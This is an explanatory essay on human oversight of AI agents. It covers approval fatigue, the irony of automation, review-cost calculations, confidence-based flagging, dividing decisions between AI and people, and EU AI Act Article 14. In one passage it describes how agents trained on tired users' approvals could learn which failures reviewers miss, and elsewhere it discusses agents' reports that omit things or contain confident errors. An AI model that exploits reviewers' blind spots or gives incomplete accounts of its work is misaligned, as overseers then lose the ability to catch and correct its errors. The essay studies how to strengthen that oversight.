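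A plan has a similar limitation, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately kept their drafts consistent with the plans, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a draft that departed from its plan.

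### Does oversight make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies currently develop and deploy agents damages the human oversight that is supposed to make them safe. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" in a position paper published in August 2026.

People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while checking whether each of its actions is accurate, safe and appropriate. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than people can review them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many requests, people develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

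Over time, people who use AI agents also do less of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does on its own, the less its operators practice, and the less they know about the current situation when they need to step in. They still have to handle the unusual cases, which require the most skill, after losing much of their own.

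Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's ratings or approvals. If tired users approve plans because they are fluent and easy to skim, developers may train agents to produce more plans like that, which people will then examine even less. An agent could also learn which failures users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and it could happen even if no developer wants users to be less careful.

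The evidence for these steps is uneven. Liu and colleagues' experiments support the claim about lost skill, though the loss may depend on how people use the AI. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older automation, chatbots or people's own accounts. For example, they mention a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that people will miss more of an agent's errors.

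The Anthropic trial also provides little evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Participants deferred to the agent within about an hour, which is too soon for long-term loss of skill to be the cause. They may have deferred because the agent spoke first and argued for only one option. To show such a decline, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many errors they catch.

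One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues address is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. These are good reasons to expect that people will find it difficult to adapt, but they don't show that people will be unable to.

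Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but expect agents to erode the attention and skill people need to use them. Tools also can't correct a workload that exhausts reviewers. The experiments on explanations support part of this reply, since people often don't check an explanation when checking it takes effort.

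The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that people want different and sometimes conflicting things from agents. They add that training on human preferences can't be the whole solution if people prefer agreeable, confident answers that make them less critical.

A weaker version of this objection is harder to dismiss. Agents may improve faster than their reviewers decline. The share of tasks in which an error gets through is

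uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − recovery rate)

Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2% of tasks, while the share of those errors that the reviewer catches falls from 50% to 20%. The reviewer has become much worse at catching errors, as Mitchell and colleagues predict, but uncaught errors still fall from 5% of tasks to 1.6%.

Even with fewer errors, total harm rises if the average uncaught error becomes more than about three times as harmful. That could happen if people respond to more reliable agents by letting them make payments, delete data or change important systems with less supervision.

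## Which measures could work for agent reports, and at what cost

Catching more of an agent's errors usually takes more of a reviewer's time, and that time is already scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude come from agents waiting for human input.

Few experiments have tested how people review agents' work, so most judgments about how to spend reviewing time have to be based on experiments with single AI recommendations.

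### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on finished agent work. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks for two, and had a defect that made the checks fail for the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

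Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't prove that participants would have caught the others with five more minutes. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

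A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the overall catch rate was almost the same before the first visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

### Four questions about each measure

A measure that works for a single recommendation may fail for an agent's report. It may take too long when the report is long, or cost more than the errors it prevents. It may miss errors the agent makes confidently, or things the report leaves out. It may also become a ritual, in which the reviewer completes every step but would have approved the report anyway. A substantive review, by contrast, would change the outcome if the work were wrong.

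The table applies these tests to the main measures, and its last column gives the kind of evidence behind each row. Where that evidence is about single recommendations, the other entries in the row are inferences about agents.

| Measure | Does it work for long reports? | Does it catch confident errors and omissions? | Cost per report | Risk of ritual | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to evidence | Yes, for claims people check | Errors yes, omissions rarely | Low to moderate | Moderate: a link can look like proof | Single recommendations |
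| Full independent judgment first | Rarely practical | Both, if the reviewer has the raw material | High | Moderate: token answers | Single recommendations |
| Own view on a few decisions first | Yes | Only on those decisions | Moderate | Moderate, but leaves a record | Single recommendations |
| Short delay | No | Rarely | Low | High | Single recommendations |
| Uncertainty flags | Yes, if they mark specific claims | Neither | Low | Moderate: people may neglect the rest | Single recommendations |
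| Arguments for and against | Yes, for a few decisions | Some errors, few omissions | Moderate | Moderate | Single recommendations |
| Questions about assumptions | Yes, for selected steps | Some errors, few missing steps | Moderate | Moderate | **Agent-style plans**: no proven gain over asking nothing |
| Automatic checks | Yes | Only what the checks cover | Low | High: a pass can look like proof | **Agent code**: silent defects got through |
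| Sample compared with logs and sources | Yes | Both, if the sample and records include them | Moderate to high | Low, if the sample is random | Untested proposal |
| Planted errors with feedback | Yes | Only the kinds planted | Low to moderate | Moderate: people learn the pattern | **Agent code**: suggestive only |
| Pay or accountability for accuracy | Yes, if people have time to check | Depends on how they check | Varies | Moderate: people may reject too much | Single recommendations and older automation |

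The evidence on planted errors is only suggestive because everyone in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment received feedback. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, but practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

Omissions are the hardest test in the table because finding them requires information from outside the report. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest having software do the checks that need no judgment, which would leave people more time for the rest.

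Employers might detect ritual review from reviewers' behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who ask for no further information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may change their behaviour to score well. A reviewer who knows the employer times reviews can leave a report open on the screen.

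Typing can also be a misleading sign of attention. In the coding experiment, people were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. Software that treated constant typing as attention would have rated the less successful reviews higher.

### What review costs

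The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a team receives 200 agent reports a week, and 10 contain a serious error. Skimming a report takes 3 minutes and catches 20% of errors. Forming a full independent judgment takes 30 minutes and catches 60%. The team could also form full independent judgments on only 40 flagged reports, which contain half the errors, and skim the other 160.

| Policy | Hours a week | Errors caught | Extra hours per extra error caught, compared with skimming |
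|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 10 | 2 | – |
| Full judgment on flagged reports, skim the rest | 28 | 4 | 9 |
| Full judgment on everything | 100 | 6 | 22.5 |

The third policy takes 72 more hours of reviewers' time than the second and catches two more errors. The extra review is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than 36 hours of a reviewer's time. This may be true of a report on the safety of a bridge, but not of a summary of customer comments.

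The result for the second policy depends on the quality of the flag. If q is the share of errors that the flagged reports contain, then

errors caught = 10 × [0.6q + 0.2(1 − q)] = 2 + 4q

The policy takes 28 hours whatever the value of q.

| Share of errors in the 40 flagged reports | Errors caught | Extra hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 45 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9 |
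| 80% | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The flagged reports make up 20% of the total, so if they contain 20% of the errors, flagging is no better than choosing reports at random. Each extra error then takes as much work to catch as it would if every report got full judgment. Flagging can do worse than chance if it relies on the agent's confidence and the agent is most confident when it is wrong.

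The assumption that a flag finds half the errors is fairly modest, since it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, which is lower than language models typically reached on factual questions. But an agent's confidence in a whole report may be less informative than a model's confidence in one fact.

Flags can also change how people read the other reports. If reviewers trust the unflagged reports so much that they catch only 5% of the errors in them instead of 20%, the total number of errors caught falls from 4 to 3.25. The calculation also leaves out sound reports that reviewers wrongly send back. If 5% of sound reports were sent back after full judgment, reviewers would send back 9.5 a week by applying it to every report, but fewer than two by applying it only to flagged ones.

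A trial in computer security suggests that good sorting can save a lot of time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts check emails users have reported as possible phishing. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as analysts without it, and their verdicts were more accurate.

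The agent's ordering of the emails and its explanations each accounted for a significant part of the gain in efficiency, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of sorting. Finding more phishing emails per minute also doesn't show how many are left in the last part of the queue. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

### Dividing cases between AI and people

A flag can determine which cases people see, rather than how closely they look at each one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this on fact-checking. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 version.

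In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, adjusted by the researchers to be well calibrated, and they could search the web. Each right answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate estimates also improved their chance of winning $20.

The researchers wanted to know how often people are right when they see a given AI estimate. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x, then the AI should decide alone when

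max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The left side is the AI's accuracy if it chooses the more likely answer. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which is more often than the AI would have been. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

In the second stage, 2,000 other people tested five policies. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone and the average human time per statement, counting the statements the AI decided.

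| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
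| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people its estimate every time, and took less than half as much of their time. Showing people the estimate on the remaining cases made no significant difference, because an estimate near 50% gives them little information. If people have to decide every case, they should see the estimate, which raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. The three broad levels worked as well as exact figures.

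People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while weighing the AI's evidence properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and others instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

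The method is harder to apply to agents. It requires a reliable probability for each case, and past cases with known answers to calibrate those probabilities. A report contains many claims and choices, so a reviewer could not use one probability for the whole report to decide which of them to examine. An organisation could instead divide the work by decision, for example by letting the agent choose a chart format while a person decides which customers to exclude from an analysis.

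Nobody reviews the AI's confident errors under this policy. That is acceptable in the experiment, where the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible and all mistakes count equally. An organisation where some errors do more harm than others should compare the probability of each error multiplied by its harm, so that a 2% chance of deleting a customer database gets more attention than a 30% chance of a clumsy sentence.

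### A review procedure

The evidence would justify a four-step procedure for reports with high stakes or a flag. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Record a view on the few decisions that matter.** Before reading the agent's recommendation, the reviewer sees the options for perhaps three decisions that could change the conclusion, and writes down a choice and a reason. The list has to come without the agent's preferences.
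2. **Question the assumptions.** For each decision, the reviewer writes down what the agent's choice assumes and what evidence would count against it.
3. **Check a sample against raw evidence.** The reviewer compares some claims with their sources and some reported actions with the log. The sample should include the claims on which the conclusion depends, plus others chosen at random.
4. **Log what changed.** The record includes the reviewer's first view, the final decision, the evidence they opened and the reason for any change.

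Limiting the first step to a few decisions keeps it manageable. In the Anthropic trial, the agent's preferences on four analytical decisions predicted most of the final recommendations, so a reviewer can learn a lot by examining only a few choices. But reviewers may still abandon a view they have written down, since participants who had already taken a position often switched when the agent contradicted them. Reviewers should therefore record a reason in the log whenever they change their minds. A good reason might be that the agent found a problem in the data.

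The evidence for the questions in the second step is weaker, because Ghosh and colleagues did not find that questions about assumptions worked significantly better than no questions. These questions are most useful if they help the reviewer decide what to look up in the third step.

Random sampling is much more likely to catch widespread errors than isolated ones. Suppose a report makes 50 claims and the reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance of sampling at least one wrong claim is 69% if five are wrong, but only 20% if one is. The reviewer should therefore always check the claims that could overturn the conclusion.

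With the log, the employer can see whether reviews accomplish anything. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a record of approvals and rejections can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents before deployment, likewise treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. The employer could measure that rate by planting test reports, since it knows which of them are wrong.

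If the four steps take 30 minutes, they take as long as the full judgment in the example, so the team can't apply them to all 200 reports. It should still apply them to a few unflagged reports chosen at random, to estimate how many errors the flag misses. Five such reports would add two and a quarter hours a week. A useful estimate would take months, because only about 3% of the unflagged reports contain an error.

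Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the agent's work. An analyst who needs the report to meet a deadline is a poor choice of reviewer, however good the review procedure is.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under these rules, but one that summarises sales figures usually would not.

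Article 14 requires only that overseers be made aware of automation bias, and awareness did little to protect Skitka's students from their automated aid's wrong instructions. The article sets no minimum recovery rate, so a provider could tell overseers about the bias without anyone measuring whether they catch errors. *READY or Not* cites researchers who warn that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

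Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

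### The case against a human veto

Letting reviewers override an AI can make decisions less accurate when the AI is much better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a far stronger model than GPT-4o. They predict it would classify 86.4% of statements correctly on its own, but accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its estimates and decided every case. The best division of work would leave 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7% accuracy, hardly better than the AI alone.

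The researchers did not repeat the experiment with the new model, so the prediction assumes that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. People might defer more to a model they know to be better. Still, reviewers would find it hard even to match the model's accuracy. If they accepted 95% of its right answers, they would have to correct about 32% of its wrong ones. The problem also extends beyond fact-checking. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

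The main reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. An organisation may want a person to answer for a decision, and someone refused a loan may want a person to hear their objection. Some choices in an agent's report have no right answer, so accuracy can't settle who should make them. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some settings, and calculated the best policy for that case too. Even an organisation that cares only about accuracy needs people to check some of the AI's work, or it may not notice when the AI starts failing in a new way.

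Substantive review matters because a reviewer who approves everything can't explain the decisions they sign and won't notice a new kind of failure.

An organisation can also keep human review without giving each reviewer the final decision. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 two-option cases, and a reviewer rejects 5% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the reviewer's decision is final, accuracy falls to about 92%. If each disagreement instead goes to a second person who examines the raw evidence and decides correctly 90% of the time, accuracy rises to about 96%, and about seven of the 100 cases need a second review.
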